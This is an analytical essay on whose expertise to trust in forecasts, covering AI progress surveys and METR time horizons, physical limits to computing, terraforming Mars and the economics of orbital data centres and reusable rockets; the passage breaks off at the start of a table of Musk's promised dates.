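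The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* follows the reasoning of Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps to run LEAP. Before answering, Mayland looked up the mathematics institute's rules. It accepts a solution only after publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. For a "yes" by the end of 2027, someone would therefore have had to publish a solution before the end of 2025. Mayland gave a 2% chance of a "yes" by the 2027 deadline, whatever AI might achieve. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median, and 80% for 2040. Hassabis's statement influenced him more than anything else.

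The Navier–Stokes proof became public in September 2026, so the two years can't end before September 2028, and Europa Press' *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) confirms that the institute will not validate it sooner. On Mayland's reading, the answer will therefore be "no" at the first deadline, more than a year after AI solved two of the problems. But LEAP's wording requires only a credible report, and someone could argue that the institute has already made one. In September, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) cautiously described the problem as having "apparently been settled". In December, its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) welcomed the announcement of a "found and formally verified" proof of the Riemann hypothesis, while insisting that the institute's own evaluation would stay unhurried.

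The choice between these readings completely reverses the ranking of the forecasters.

| Forecast for the end of 2027 | Probability | Brier score if "yes" | Brier score if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayland | 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| LEAP's median expert | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| An expert more optimistic than 90% of the panel | 44.5% | 0.31 | 0.20 |

If the answer is "no", the people who understood AI's progress best may get the worst scores. Forecasters would then have scored well by reading a prize's rules carefully, which is a forecasting skill, but most people will think LEAP measured a different one.

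The forecasts for 2027 and 2030 therefore can't show how well experts understood AI, because nobody can tell how much the rules, rather than doubts about AI, lowered them. The 2040 forecast is more useful because fifteen years leaves plenty of time for the paperwork (the institute took about seven years over the Poincaré conjecture). The median expert's 40% chance of failure must therefore have come mostly from doubt that AI could do the mathematics or that anyone would accept the result. AI did the mathematics within a year of the survey. The quarter of experts who gave less than about 30% for 2040 were badly wrong about AI's mathematical ability, even if their forecasts for the earlier deadlines later score well.

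### Superforecasters overtake the experts

Between 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their ratings of AI's likely effect on society about twice as much as experts did. LEAP asked both groups to rate that effect by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

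On some questions, superforecasters now expected faster progress than the experts. One of these questions used time horizon, a measure from METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, with length measured by how long a skilled person would take. LEAP asked when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

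The panel also predicted the longest such horizon by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could manage 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. Nearly all the progress the panel expected by December had happened by early May.

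METR's latest figures suggest that even the superforecasters' date of 2028 is too late. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. One model managed 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, and at that rate a later model would reach eight hours by about October. METR also reported horizons of up to 27 hours, but it measured those at a 50% success rate on a new set of harder tasks, so they can't be used to settle LEAP's question. A horizon at 80% is always shorter than one at 50%, and it may not have grown at exactly the same speed.

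Both groups expected rapid progress on software tasks, but neither expected AGI soon. LEAP defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a top-tenth professional at nine out of ten useful tasks in every desk-based occupation, for no more than five times the cost of a person. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The superforecasters' short-range forecasts have so far been too low, but that doesn't prove these dates are too late, because a system could do long programming tasks well and still fail at much of the work in other occupations.

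### Confident forecasts that failed

Enthusiasts have also made many wrong predictions, including some who knew AI as well as anyone alive. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, almost thirty years after their deadline. In 1965 Simon went further and wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

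Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology, and the Mayo Clinic employed about 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told The New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

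Hinton was well qualified to predict how well a neural network would read a scan, but less qualified to predict how many radiologists hospitals would want. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, decide which scans to do and take legal responsibility for the results. Cheaper scans may also lead doctors to order more of them. Someone who ran a radiology department would have known most of this but might have underestimated the software.

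Companies made similar mistakes with self-driving cars. In September 2016 John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. The following month Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he promised more than a million robotaxis in 2020. Tesla did not open a robotaxi service until June 2025, with a few cars in Austin and an employee in each. At the end of 2024 self-driving cars provided an estimated 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips, according to the baseline the Forecasting Research Institute gave LEAP's panel.

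Mayland expects self-driving cars to spread more slowly than LEAP's other panellists do. He started from a share of 0.27% and assumed it would double every year, which gave 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert forecast 7.3% and 20%. Mayland compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because companies have to build the cars and win permission city by city. Whether his 2027 forecast is closer than the median won't be known until the end of that year.

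Most predictions of AGI have been too vague to fail so clearly. In March 2024 Musk wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. It is hard to count that forecast as correct, because LEAP's experts evidently thought in spring 2026 that even AI better than most professionals was still to come. But Musk didn't say how to measure this, so a supporter could cite AI's work in mathematics in 2026 and argue that he was only a little early.

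Like the famous denials of flight and space travel, these failures are not a fair sample, because nobody has counted the AI predictions from 2016 that came true. But they do show that people with deep knowledge of AI have made large errors about when others would use it.

### Which knowledge helped?

| Question | Who came closer | What may have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and Olympiad gold, forecast in 2022 | Domain experts, though both groups were far too low | Knowledge of AI research, or higher hopes for technology in general |
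| MATH scores, forecast in 2021 | Steinhardt's forecasters rather than Steinhardt, though both were far too low | Unclear |
| AI solving a Millennium problem | Hassabis rather than Bridson | Inside knowledge of AI, and of how close mathematicians were on one problem |
| LEAP's 2027 deadline for that problem | Those who gave it almost no chance, if the strict reading holds | Reading the rules |
| Eight-hour software tasks | Probably superforecasters, though METR's trend is faster still | Willingness to revise after earlier misses |
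| Radiologists and self-driving cars | People who expected slow adoption | Knowledge of the job, the regulations and the manufacturing |

Knowledge of AI seems to have helped forecasters most in predicting what the systems would be able to do, and much less in predicting what hospitals, passengers and regulators would do with them. Superforecasters predicted AI's abilities poorly in 2022, when they had little experience of forecasting AI, and seem to have learned from that. Both groups underestimated progress on nearly every question about ability, though the enthusiasts overestimated the pace of adoption on several questions.

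All this rests on very few independent questions. If *m* questions have an average correlation of *r* with one another, they carry about as much information as

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. The 2022 tournament, Steinhardt's contest and LEAP supply about a dozen resolved or nearly resolved questions on AI's abilities. If the correlation between them is 0.5, which is a guess, they are worth fewer than two independent questions. Telling one good forecaster from a slightly better one takes hundreds. A person who expected language models to improve quickly would have looked brilliant on almost all of the dozen, whether they understood the technology or were simply optimistic about it.

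## What can a physicist or planetary scientist rule out?

A physicist doesn't need a long record of scored forecasts to reject a perpetual-motion machine, because conservation of energy forbids every version. On such questions, someone who knows the relevant law can be far more certain than any forecaster working from past events. But scientists also call things impossible when they only mean that one design won't work, or that nobody will pay for it. Those judgements deserve much less trust.

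A physical limit follows from a law of nature and applies to every builder. For example, no spacecraft will travel faster than light. An engineering limit applies to one kind of design, so a builder may avoid it by choosing another. Forecasters also have to allow for money, demand and luck. Computing has well-studied examples of each.

### How far computers are from the limits of physics

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer can't erase information without giving off heat. The information has to go somewhere, and if it doesn't move to another part of the computer, it ends up in the random motion of molecules. Erasing one bit, a single 0 or 1, releases at least

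*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *T* is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 K, this comes to 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A modern computer uses about 10⁻¹⁷ joules each time it flips a switch, according to *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), which is some 3,500 times more.

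The exact wording of a limit matters. Landauer's bound sets a minimum amount of heat that a computer must release, but only for operations that lose information. In the 1950s John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, speculated that every logical operation must release that much heat. He was wrong. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle do any calculation without losing information, as Lloyd recounts in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*.

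Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, also calculates how fast a computer could run. Under quantum mechanics, a system with energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/(π*ħ*) elementary operations per second, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. For one kilogram of matter, counting all its energy (*E* = *mc*²), the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many companies have used to train AI, performs about 10¹⁵ calculations per second. Even if each calculation counts as 100,000 elementary operations, the limit is more than 10³⁰ times higher.

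Computers may never get near the limit. A computer at the limit would have to turn all its matter into energy, so its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion. Just to get rid of its errors, it would need an energy flow of about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

Limits on a particular kind of chip are much closer. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated that CMOS chips, the standard kind, could perform at most 4.7 × 10¹⁵ simple calculations per joule, about 200 times better than the chips of 2023. They considered the energy needed to switch transistors reliably and charge the wires between them, as well as leakage current. The estimate is rough, since their range for transistor switching alone spans a factor of more than 3,000. It also leaves out chips that avoid erasing information, so it is an engineering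 limit. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) reports that ordinary memory cells have a limit too, since they can't get down to Landauer's bound even with unlimited time to erase each bit.

Chipmakers have got round one limit that looked like a law of nature, as Markov (2014) describes in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*. They print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask, and light can be focused only so finely. Even with the best lenses, the 193-nanometre lasers they used should have produced no details smaller than about 69 nanometres. Engineers learned to distort the mask so that its blurred image had the right shape, and used the same lasers to make the 22-nanometre generation of chips. The optics was correct, but it didn't require the mask to look like the finished circuit.

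Even a correct physical limit is little help in predicting when progress will stop. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, could continue for 150 years under Lloyd's bound and 600 under another physicist's. When Markov was writing, the chip industry's experts expected it to last 10–20 more years. Their forecasts weren't reliable either. They had once predicted 10-gigahertz processors for a generation of chips that reached 3–4 gigahertz, because they assumed someone would solve problems that were still open.

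These limits give no reason to think that superintelligence is impossible. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* estimates that the human brain does about 10¹⁵ calculations per joule. The limit for CMOS chips is about five times higher. Both figures are very uncertain, but the brain proves that matter can think using only as much power as a dim light bulb. Whether and when people will build a machine that thinks better are questions for other experts.

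### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue that people could take the planet Mercury apart in about 31 years and use the metal to surround the Sun with solar collectors. Six hours of the Sun's energy would then be enough to launch probes to every galaxy within reach. They wanted to show how easily aliens could have reached us, which makes it more puzzling that we see none. The steps of their argument have very different kinds of support.

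| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts | Measurement |
| Half of Mercury's mass could cover a sphere around the Sun, at Mercury's distance, with iron half a millimetre thick | Measurement and geometry |
| Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives off in about 80 minutes | Physics |
| A third of the sunlight on the collectors becomes usable power at Mercury, and a tenth of that power throws material into space | Guesses about machines, within what physics allows |
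| Turning the material into working collectors takes five years | Assumed machines |
| Mines and factories grow as fast as the power supply, without human workers | Assumed machines that can build more of themselves |

The project would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. On these figures, the panels would power enough mining in five years to build roughly 670 square kilometres of collectors. Those would power the next round, and about six rounds would produce enough collectors to surround the Sun. Most of the planet would be mined in the last four years.

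A physicist can check the energy and find nothing wrong, but the speed depends almost entirely on what is assumed about the machines. If each round of copying took 50 years instead of five, the job would take about 300 years. If each round took 500 years, as it would for a self-copying space probe designed in 1980, the job would take about 3,000 years. If the machines couldn't build more of themselves, this growth wouldn't happen.

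Armstrong and Sandberg consider self-replicating machines plausible "over the next few millennia" because living cells already copy themselves, and they assume that people will eventually manage anything nature does and automate any task that humans can perform. They admit that it is easy to show that a machine is compatible with known physics, but much harder to estimate "when, how and if" anyone could build it. Their 31 years is therefore how long the project would take once the machines exist, and nobody knows when it could start.

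Physics does rule out the version of the plan that uses mirrors to direct sunlight onto Mercury. Mirrors can't heat a target beyond the temperature of the Sun's surface, so any number of them could deliver at most about 5 × 10²¹ watts to Mercury, one 80,000th of the Sun's output. *Eternity in six hours* avoids this limit by having the collectors convert the sunlight first and then beam the power to Mercury.

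### How much carbon dioxide does Mars have?

Scientists have discussed terraforming Mars, or making it more like Earth, since the astronomer Carl Sagan raised the idea in 1971. Mars averages about 210 K (−63 °C), and its air pressure is about 6 millibars, less than 1% of Earth's. The obvious way to warm the planet was to thicken its air with its own carbon dioxide, which traps heat. Scientists long believed that carbonate rocks held the remains of a much thicker ancient atmosphere. In 2015, Elon Musk suggested using nuclear bombs to release the frozen carbon dioxide at the poles.

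Warming Mars enough for liquid water would take about 1,000 millibars of carbon dioxide, so the plan depends on how much Mars has left. Jakosky and Edwards (2018), in *Inventory of CO2 available for terraforming Mars*, used 20 years of new spacecraft data to estimate how much each possible source could add.

| Source of carbon dioxide | Pressure it could add (millibars) | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
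| Frozen at the poles | About 6 | Fairly easy to release by heating |
| Trapped inside polar water ice | Far below 150 | May not exist |
| Stuck to grains of soil | Under 40 | Heat would take about 10,000 years to sink 100 metres |
| Carbonate rocks near the surface | 12–150 | Needs strip-mining and heating to about 300 °C |
| Carbonate rocks deep in the crust | Perhaps 1,000 | Out of reach |
| Gas that has escaped into space | Over 500 | Gone for good |

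Jakosky and Edwards take 20 millibars as the highest pressure anyone could realistically achieve. This would warm Mars by less than 10 K, but stable liquid water needs about 60 K of warming. Better measurements are unlikely to close such a large gap. Even if every source except the deep rocks were at its upper limit, the pressure would reach only about 350 millibars.

To work out whether Mars has enough carbon dioxide, planetary scientists needed radar measurements of buried ice, maps of the planet's minerals and data on how fast its air escapes into space. A generalist could not have worked it out from base rates, so the planetary scientists' judgement deserves nearly all the weight on this question.

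But they concluded only that people can't terraform Mars in the foreseeable future with the carbon dioxide available there. They set aside artificial greenhouse gases at the start, because these don't last long and nobody can feasibly supply them with current technology. News reports often dropped these conditions. NAU, Edwards's university in Arizona, lists some of the coverage, including the Quartz headline "NASA says nobody—not even Elon Musk—can terraform Mars".

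### Other ways to warm Mars

A warmer planet radiates more heat, and any method has to make up for that loss. Kite, Essunfeld and colleagues (2026), in *A research roadmap for assessing the feasibility of warming Mars*, calculate how much power it would take to warm the planet by 35 K, enough for a season above freezing over large areas:

σ(245⁴ − 210⁴) × *A* ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁶ watts

Here σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to radiated heat, and *A* is the surface area of Mars. The answer is more than 600 times the rate at which people on Earth use energy, so a realistic method has to bring in more sunlight or trap more heat.

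Ansari, Kite and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility of keeping Mars warm with nanoparticles*, propose releasing metal rods about nine thousandths of a millimetre long into the Martian air. The rods would let sunlight reach the ground but block much of the heat escaping to space. In two climate models, releasing 30 litres of rods per second warmed Mars by roughly 30 K or more. Weight for weight, the rods were over 5,000 times more effective than the best greenhouse gases. The proposal doesn't contradict the 2018 finding. Ansari and colleagues cite it and accept that Mars probably lacks enough carbon dioxide to warm the planet, which is why they propose rods instead.

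The models assumed that each rod would stay in the air for ten years. Making enough rods would take about a thousandth as much metal as Earth produces, and Mars has no factories. The models also kept the particles in a fixed layer, but wind would move real ones. *Atmospheric dynamics of IR-active particles released from Mars' surface* (2025) addressed this last problem by using a climate model that moves the particles around. Landefeld and Lesch (2026) report in *3D Global Climate Simulations of Synthetic Mars Warming* that such simulations suggest the particles' own warming helps to lift them.

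Landefeld and Lesch also ran a simulation in which they replaced all the natural dust on Mars with aluminium nanoparticles, released once, and placed a huge sheet of reflective ice in a deep basin. Over a Martian year, the planet averaged about 3 K colder than in a run with the same ice and ordinary dust. Ansari and colleagues had assumed a constant supply of particles, which this simulation deliberately left out, so the result is evidence only against a version of the idea in which a single release starts a warming that keeps itself going. Landefeld and Lesch say that it shows neither that the method fails outright nor that it works without restriction.

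The biggest unknown is how long the particles would stay in the atmosphere. Kite and colleagues say the particles would need to last at least four months, and nobody has measured this in Mars-like conditions. Global dust storms on Mars fade in about three months, while particles in Earth's stratosphere last about a year. The cost is nearly as uncertain. The roadmap's estimate for 35 K of warming works out at $14–46 billion a year and could be wrong by a factor of ten. The estimate also assumes that shipping to Mars will cost $2,000 per kilogram, a fiftieth of today's advertised price.

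Kite and colleagues gain if funders find the idea promising, which makes them more credible when they write of the various warming methods, "No method has been shown to clear this high bar". They also describe a much more modest option, which is to cover the ground with aerogel, a very light solid that lets sunlight in and keeps heat from escaping. Three centimetres of it can warm the ground beneath by more than 60 K. Even at the roadmap's low shipping price, sending enough to cover one square kilometre would cost about $6 billion.

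*Terraforming Mars* (2026) sets out four constraints on any proposal: there must be enough material, it must produce enough warming, people must be able to make it fast enough with the power they have, and the result must last. There is too little carbon dioxide to meet the first. The metal rods seem to meet the first two, at least in models, but nobody knows whether they can meet the others. A version that makes particles from carbon in the air would need about 5 gigawatts for 35 K of warming, while all the equipment on Mars today runs on less than a kilowatt. Even a warm Mars would have unbreathable air and toxic salts in its soil.

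### How to test an impossibility claim

Anyone who calls a project impossible should be able to say which physical law it would break, and whether that law covers every design. Even if it does, the listener should allow for the chance that the expert has misread the law, as von Neumann did. A project may be possible even if nobody yet knows how to do it, and a method can be found quickly, as happened after Rutherford dismissed atomic power.

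More often the objection applies to an assumed design, so it is only as strong as its assumptions about method. It helps to ask the expert which methods they considered and which they left out. Markov gives engineers similar advice about any limit that blocks progress: "understanding its assumptions is a key to circumventing it". Claims that something is possible need the same scrutiny. Someone who says that people can dismantle Mercury in 31 years should say what machines they are assuming and whether anyone has built even a small one.

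The last question is how far the claim is from the limit. Chipmakers wanted details of 65 nanometres when the apparent limit was 69, and clever engineering has a good chance of closing a gap that small. The realistic supply of carbon dioxide on Mars is about a fiftieth of what the plan needs, so a slightly better method of extraction won't be enough. A wide margin is much weaker evidence when the claim falls within the limit. Computers could become 10³⁰ times faster without breaking Lloyd's limit, but that is no reason to expect them to be even twice as fast next year.

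These questions are just as useful for less exotic projects. Anyone who says that a data centre in orbit can or can't get rid of its heat should say how large and how hot a radiator they have assumed.

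## Will data centres move to orbit, and who is the expert on that?

An orbital data centre would be a satellite, or thousands of them, carrying AI chips and solar panels and exchanging data with the ground by radio or laser. The main attraction is sunlight. In an orbit that follows the boundary between day and night, a solar panel is almost never in shadow. Parrack and Moorhouse estimate that a panel there produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on Earth. The owner also doesn't have to wait years for a connection to the electricity grid.

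Elon Musk forecast in early 2026 that space would be the cheapest place for AI "within two years, maybe three". Few people have a bigger stake in the claim. SpaceX, which owns his AI company xAI, won approval in November for up to a million data-centre satellites, as Neenan reported, and would launch them itself. But Musk also knows things that outsiders don't, such as what it costs SpaceX to fly Starship, the giant rocket the plan depends on.

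### How large is the radiator?

The objection people raise most often is about heat. Douglas Natelson, a physicist who studies materials at very small scales, set it out in *Data centers in space make no sense to me* (2026), a post on his blog nanoscale views. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. On Earth, air or water can carry the heat away, but a vacuum is an excellent insulator, which is why a vacuum flask keeps coffee hot. A satellite has to radiate its heat into space, and each square metre of surface radiates

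*ε* × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × *T*⁴ watts.

Here *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *ε* is the emissivity, which is 1 for a perfect radiator and lower for any real one. At 300 K (27 °C) and an emissivity of 0.9, this comes to 413 watts. A flat panel has two faces, so each square metre of panel radiates 827 watts. A megawatt of heat, roughly what several hundred of the most powerful AI chips produce, therefore needs about 1,200 square metres of panel, or a square 35 metres on each side.

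The radiator would be large for a spacecraft, but the solar panels have to be larger. They supply about 300 watts per square metre in orbit, so an ideal radiator needs only about a third of their area. Anyone who can deploy enough panels to run the chips can probably also deploy a large enough radiator to cool them.

Natelson's example was a radiator at 1,000 K, where a perfect surface gives off 57 kilowatts per square metre. He estimated that radiating tens of megawatts would take hundreds to thousands of square metres. Chips can't run that hot, so the satellite would need heat pumps, which add weight and use power. His figures show that cooling is awkward but don't rule it out, and he limited his conclusion to present or near-future technology. He would rather see the money go into energy-efficient computing, which is closer to his field, so he has a mild vested interest too.

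*Orbital Data Centers* (2026), by Slava Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives a radiator area of 2,500 square metres for a megawatt of computing, twice the ideal figure even though his radiator is hotter. Five changes account for the difference, and anyone with a calculator can check them.

| Change | Area needed (square metres) |
|---|---|
| Ideal two-sided panel at 300 K | 1,210 |
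| Raise the temperature to 350 K | 650 |
| Count only one face | 1,310 |
| Allow 15% for a partly blocked view of space | 1,540 |
| Subtract 150 watts per square metre absorbed from the surroundings, such as the Sun and the Earth | 2,000 |
| Add 25% more heat from pumps, power conversion and other equipment | 2,500 |

The biggest increase arises because Turyshev counts only one side of the radiator panel. A panel that radiates equally well from both sides would need an area of only about 1,250 square metres. The other changes are sensible allowances for a real spacecraft. He puts the radiator's mass at 12.5 tonnes, less than the solar panels' 16.9 tonnes, and the whole satellite's at 34 to 59 tonnes.

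Turyshev concludes that orbital data centres are "technically feasible spacecraft systems" that would not automatically be competitive with those on Earth. The headline of Tomaswick's article about the paper, *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers* (2026), misrepresents this caveat about cost as a physical barrier. Tomaswick also understates the number of launches. At four satellites per rocket, the 170,000 satellites in Turyshev's lower case would need 42,500 launches of SpaceX's current rocket, Falcon 9. Tomaswick gives almost 9,000 over five years, which is roughly the number needed every year.

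### An error that hardly mattered

Parrack and Moorhouse came to the subject as generalists. They work at Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, and Parrack is also a physics PhD student at Stanford, according to Forethought's *will we put data centers in space*. They found that cooling would make up only 2–5% of the total cost of an orbital data centre.

Their first calculation wrongly assumed that white paint would reflect the Earth's infrared glow as well as it reflects sunlight. A surface that radiates infrared well also absorbs it well. Two readers noticed this independently, and one of them, the mechanical engineer David Denkenberger, added that the calculation included the Earth's warmth on only one side of the panel. With both corrections, a square metre of panel at 20 °C gets rid of 522 watts instead of 633, so the radiator must be about 21% bigger.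 Parrack accepted the point about infrared and estimated that the two corrections together would raise the total cost by about 1%.

Denkenberger also thought they had overestimated the cost of cooling on Earth, at $2.5–3 billion per gigawatt. He cited a study with an estimate nearer $0.7 billion, and he doubted that cooling would be cheaper in space. But he agreed that cooling in space would not ruin the economics. Specialist knowledge clearly improved the estimate, but the generalists' main conclusion about heat still held, and it matches Turyshev's.

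Less is known about how long the chips would last. Natelson warned that nobody makes AI chips hardened against radiation. Google has tested its chips for a planned five-year mission in low orbit, and a group of 12 Chinese satellites has already run a language model, but neither shows how thousands of chips would fare over several years. Parrack and Moorhouse assume that 9% of chips fail each year, based on Meta's experience on the ground, and that nobody replaces them. After five years, 38% would have failed, leaving their share of the power and cooling unused. A reader who does loosely related work thought it generous to assume that chips fail no faster in orbit than on the ground.

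Turyshev's follow-up, *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), has robots replace the parts instead. They would need to perform about 400 operations a year per megawatt, more than one a day.

### The price that orbit has to beat

Turyshev's most useful calculation takes one line. A data centre on Earth costs roughly $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt for the building, cooling and electrical equipment. He leaves out the chips, because an owner has to buy those in either case. An orbital data centre weighs about 40 kilograms per kilowatt, a figure within the range he calculated. To cost no more than the one on Earth, each kilogram can therefore cost at most

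$10,000 ÷ 40 = $250, or $40,000 ÷ 40 = $1,000.

This allowance has to cover both building and launching the satellite. SpaceX's list price for a Falcon 9 works out at $3,360 per kilogram for the launch alone, which is 3.4 to 13.5 times the whole allowance.

The true limit could be lower or higher. Every $1,000 per kilowatt that the owner spends on ground stations and operations lowers the allowance by $25. If 10% of the satellites fail each year over a five-year mission, the computing they deliver costs 27% more. But the figure for Earth covers construction and not electricity. At an assumed six cents per kilowatt-hour, supplying one kilowatt for five years costs about $2,600, which would add roughly $65 to the allowance.

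The weight matters far more, and it depends on the design.

| Design | Kilograms per kilowatt | Most that launch and building can cost, per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Gaalema and colleagues' combined panels | Under 10 | Over $1,000–4,000 |
| Turyshev's May 2026 example | 40 | $250–1,000 |
| Turyshev's August 2026 version, with robots and spares | 50–75 | $130–800 |

*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) proposes the lightest design, a thin panel with solar cells on the front, a radiator on the back and chips in between. A single satellite would be a strip 20 metres wide and 2.2 kilometres long. If it worked, even today's Falcon 9 price might fit within the most generous allowance, though with little left for building the satellite. But nearly every component would need custom development, and very light hardware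 usually costs more per kilogram to make. The design is better evidence that the 40-kilogram figure is an engineering assumption than that anyone will soon reach 10 kilograms.

Parrack and Moorhouse also have a threshold of about $250 per kilogram, but theirs is the launch price at which solar power in orbit costs the same as off-grid power from solar panels and batteries on Earth. They count the cost of the hardware separately. For a complete data centre, they estimate that orbit starts to compete at a launch price of around $100 per kilogram and might save money at $50. They put today's price at roughly $1,500.

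So the two $250 figures agree only by coincidence. Turyshev's lower limit would be much harder to meet, since building a satellite for $250 per kilogram would leave nothing for launch. His upper limit would leave $750 per kilogram for launch. The launch price is still decisive in both calculations, because no plausible design competes with a well-priced data centre on Earth while launch costs thousands of dollars per kilogram.

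Turyshev and the generalists disagree more about what the satellites could be used for. A laser link that peaks at 200 gigabits per second averages only about 26 because the satellite has to wait for ground stations and clear skies. Turyshev calculates that, at this average rate, a one-megawatt satellite could exchange up to 14.8 gigabytes with the ground for every kilowatt-hour of computing. He recommends work that needs little contact with Earth, such as running large simulations or processing other satellites' pictures. Parrack and Moorhouse expect orbital data centres to run AI models that answer users' questions.

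For text, the generalists seem to be right. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that an efficient chip uses about 0.2 joules per token (a word or part of a word). A kilowatt-hour would then produce 18 million tokens, or about 70 megabytes of text, a two-hundredth of Turyshev's limit. Video and jobs that constantly use files stored on Earth would come much closer to the limit.

### The Space Shuttle's promises

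Whether orbit becomes the cheapest place for AI by early 2029 therefore depends on launch costs, which thermal engineers have no special skill at forecasting. Rocket builders know the most about these costs, but their forecasts have often been poor.

In 1972 NASA expected a flight of its planned Space Shuttle to cost $10.5 million, or about $56 million in 2010 money. The orbiter would land like an aircraft and fly again, and planners assumed around 50 flights a year. The shuttle flew 135 times in thirty years, and never more than nine times in one year. The policy researchers Roger Pielke and Radford Byerly later put the average cost per flight at about $1.5 billion in 2010 money, roughly 27 times the 1972 estimate.

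The low flight rate alone accounts for about 40% of the overrun. Fifty flights a year at $56 million each would have cost $2.8 billion. Much of a launch programme's budget pays for staff and buildings, which cost nearly the same whether a rocket flies or not. If NASA had kept to that yearly budget but made only 4.5 flights, the actual average, each would have cost more than $600 million. NASA's engineers knew more about the shuttle than anyone, but they needed Congress to pay for it, and forecasting a high flight rate made it look cheap.

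Some outsiders saw the problem. In April 1980, a year before the space shuttle first flew, the journalist Gregg Easterbrook argued in the Washington Monthly that it would be a more expensive way to reach orbit than throwaway rockets. He was right, but one famous correct prediction is weak evidence about the judgement of journalists in general.

### Doubts about Falcon 9

The next major forecasts about reusable rockets were instead too pessimistic. In 2013 Richard Bowles, an executive at the European launch company Arianespace, called SpaceX's hopes of cheap reusable rockets a dream. SpaceX landed a Falcon 9 booster (the first stage) in December 2015 and flew one for a second time in March 2017.

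The doubters then moved from engineering to economics. In 2018 Alain Charmeau, the head of ArianeGroup, which builds Europe's Ariane rockets, pointed out that with ten launches a year and a rocket that could fly ten times, his factory would build one rocket a year. In 2020 Tory Bruno, who ran SpaceX's American rival ULA, estimated that boosters had to fly about ten times on average for reuse to break even. Musk replied that two flights were roughly enough. SpaceX launched Falcon 9 about 165 times in 2025, and by the end of that year one booster had flown more than 30 times.

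These doubters were domain experts, but they also had a financial interest, because their companies sold rockets that flew only once. Charmeau's arithmetic was fine for Europe, but SpaceX created its own demand by launching thousands of Starlink internet satellites. NASA had assumed far too many flights and SpaceX's rivals assumed too few, which is partly why both got the economics of reuse wrong. Anyone who forecasts the price of a Starship launch should say how many flights a year they expect and who will pay for them.

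The doubters were closer to the truth about what customers would pay. Falcon 9's list price was about $62 million in 2016 and is $74 million now. That is a fall after inflation, but far less than the hundredfold saving Musk used to say full reuse could bring. SpaceX has little competition, so it can keep most of what it saves. It would pay only its own costs to launch its own data centres, so orbit could become the cheapest place for SpaceX's AI several years before it is the cheapest for anyone else's.

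Past trends in launch costs don't settle the matter either. Costs would have to fall by a factor of 15 to get from $1,500 to $100 per kilogram. Terzi and Nicoli found that since the Cold War, costs have fallen 44% with each doubling of total launch activity. At that rate, the drop would take about five doublings, or 25 times as much launch activity as in all of history so far. At the Cold War rate of 17%, it would take more than 20,000 times as much. A forecaster has to decide which period Starship will resemble, and that requires knowledge of the rocket.

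### Musk's dates

Musk has put dates on many of his promises about space, so anyone can check his track record. Here are nine of the best-known promises.

| Promise | Made | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight of Falcon Heavy, a larger rocket | April 2011 | 2013 | February 2018 |
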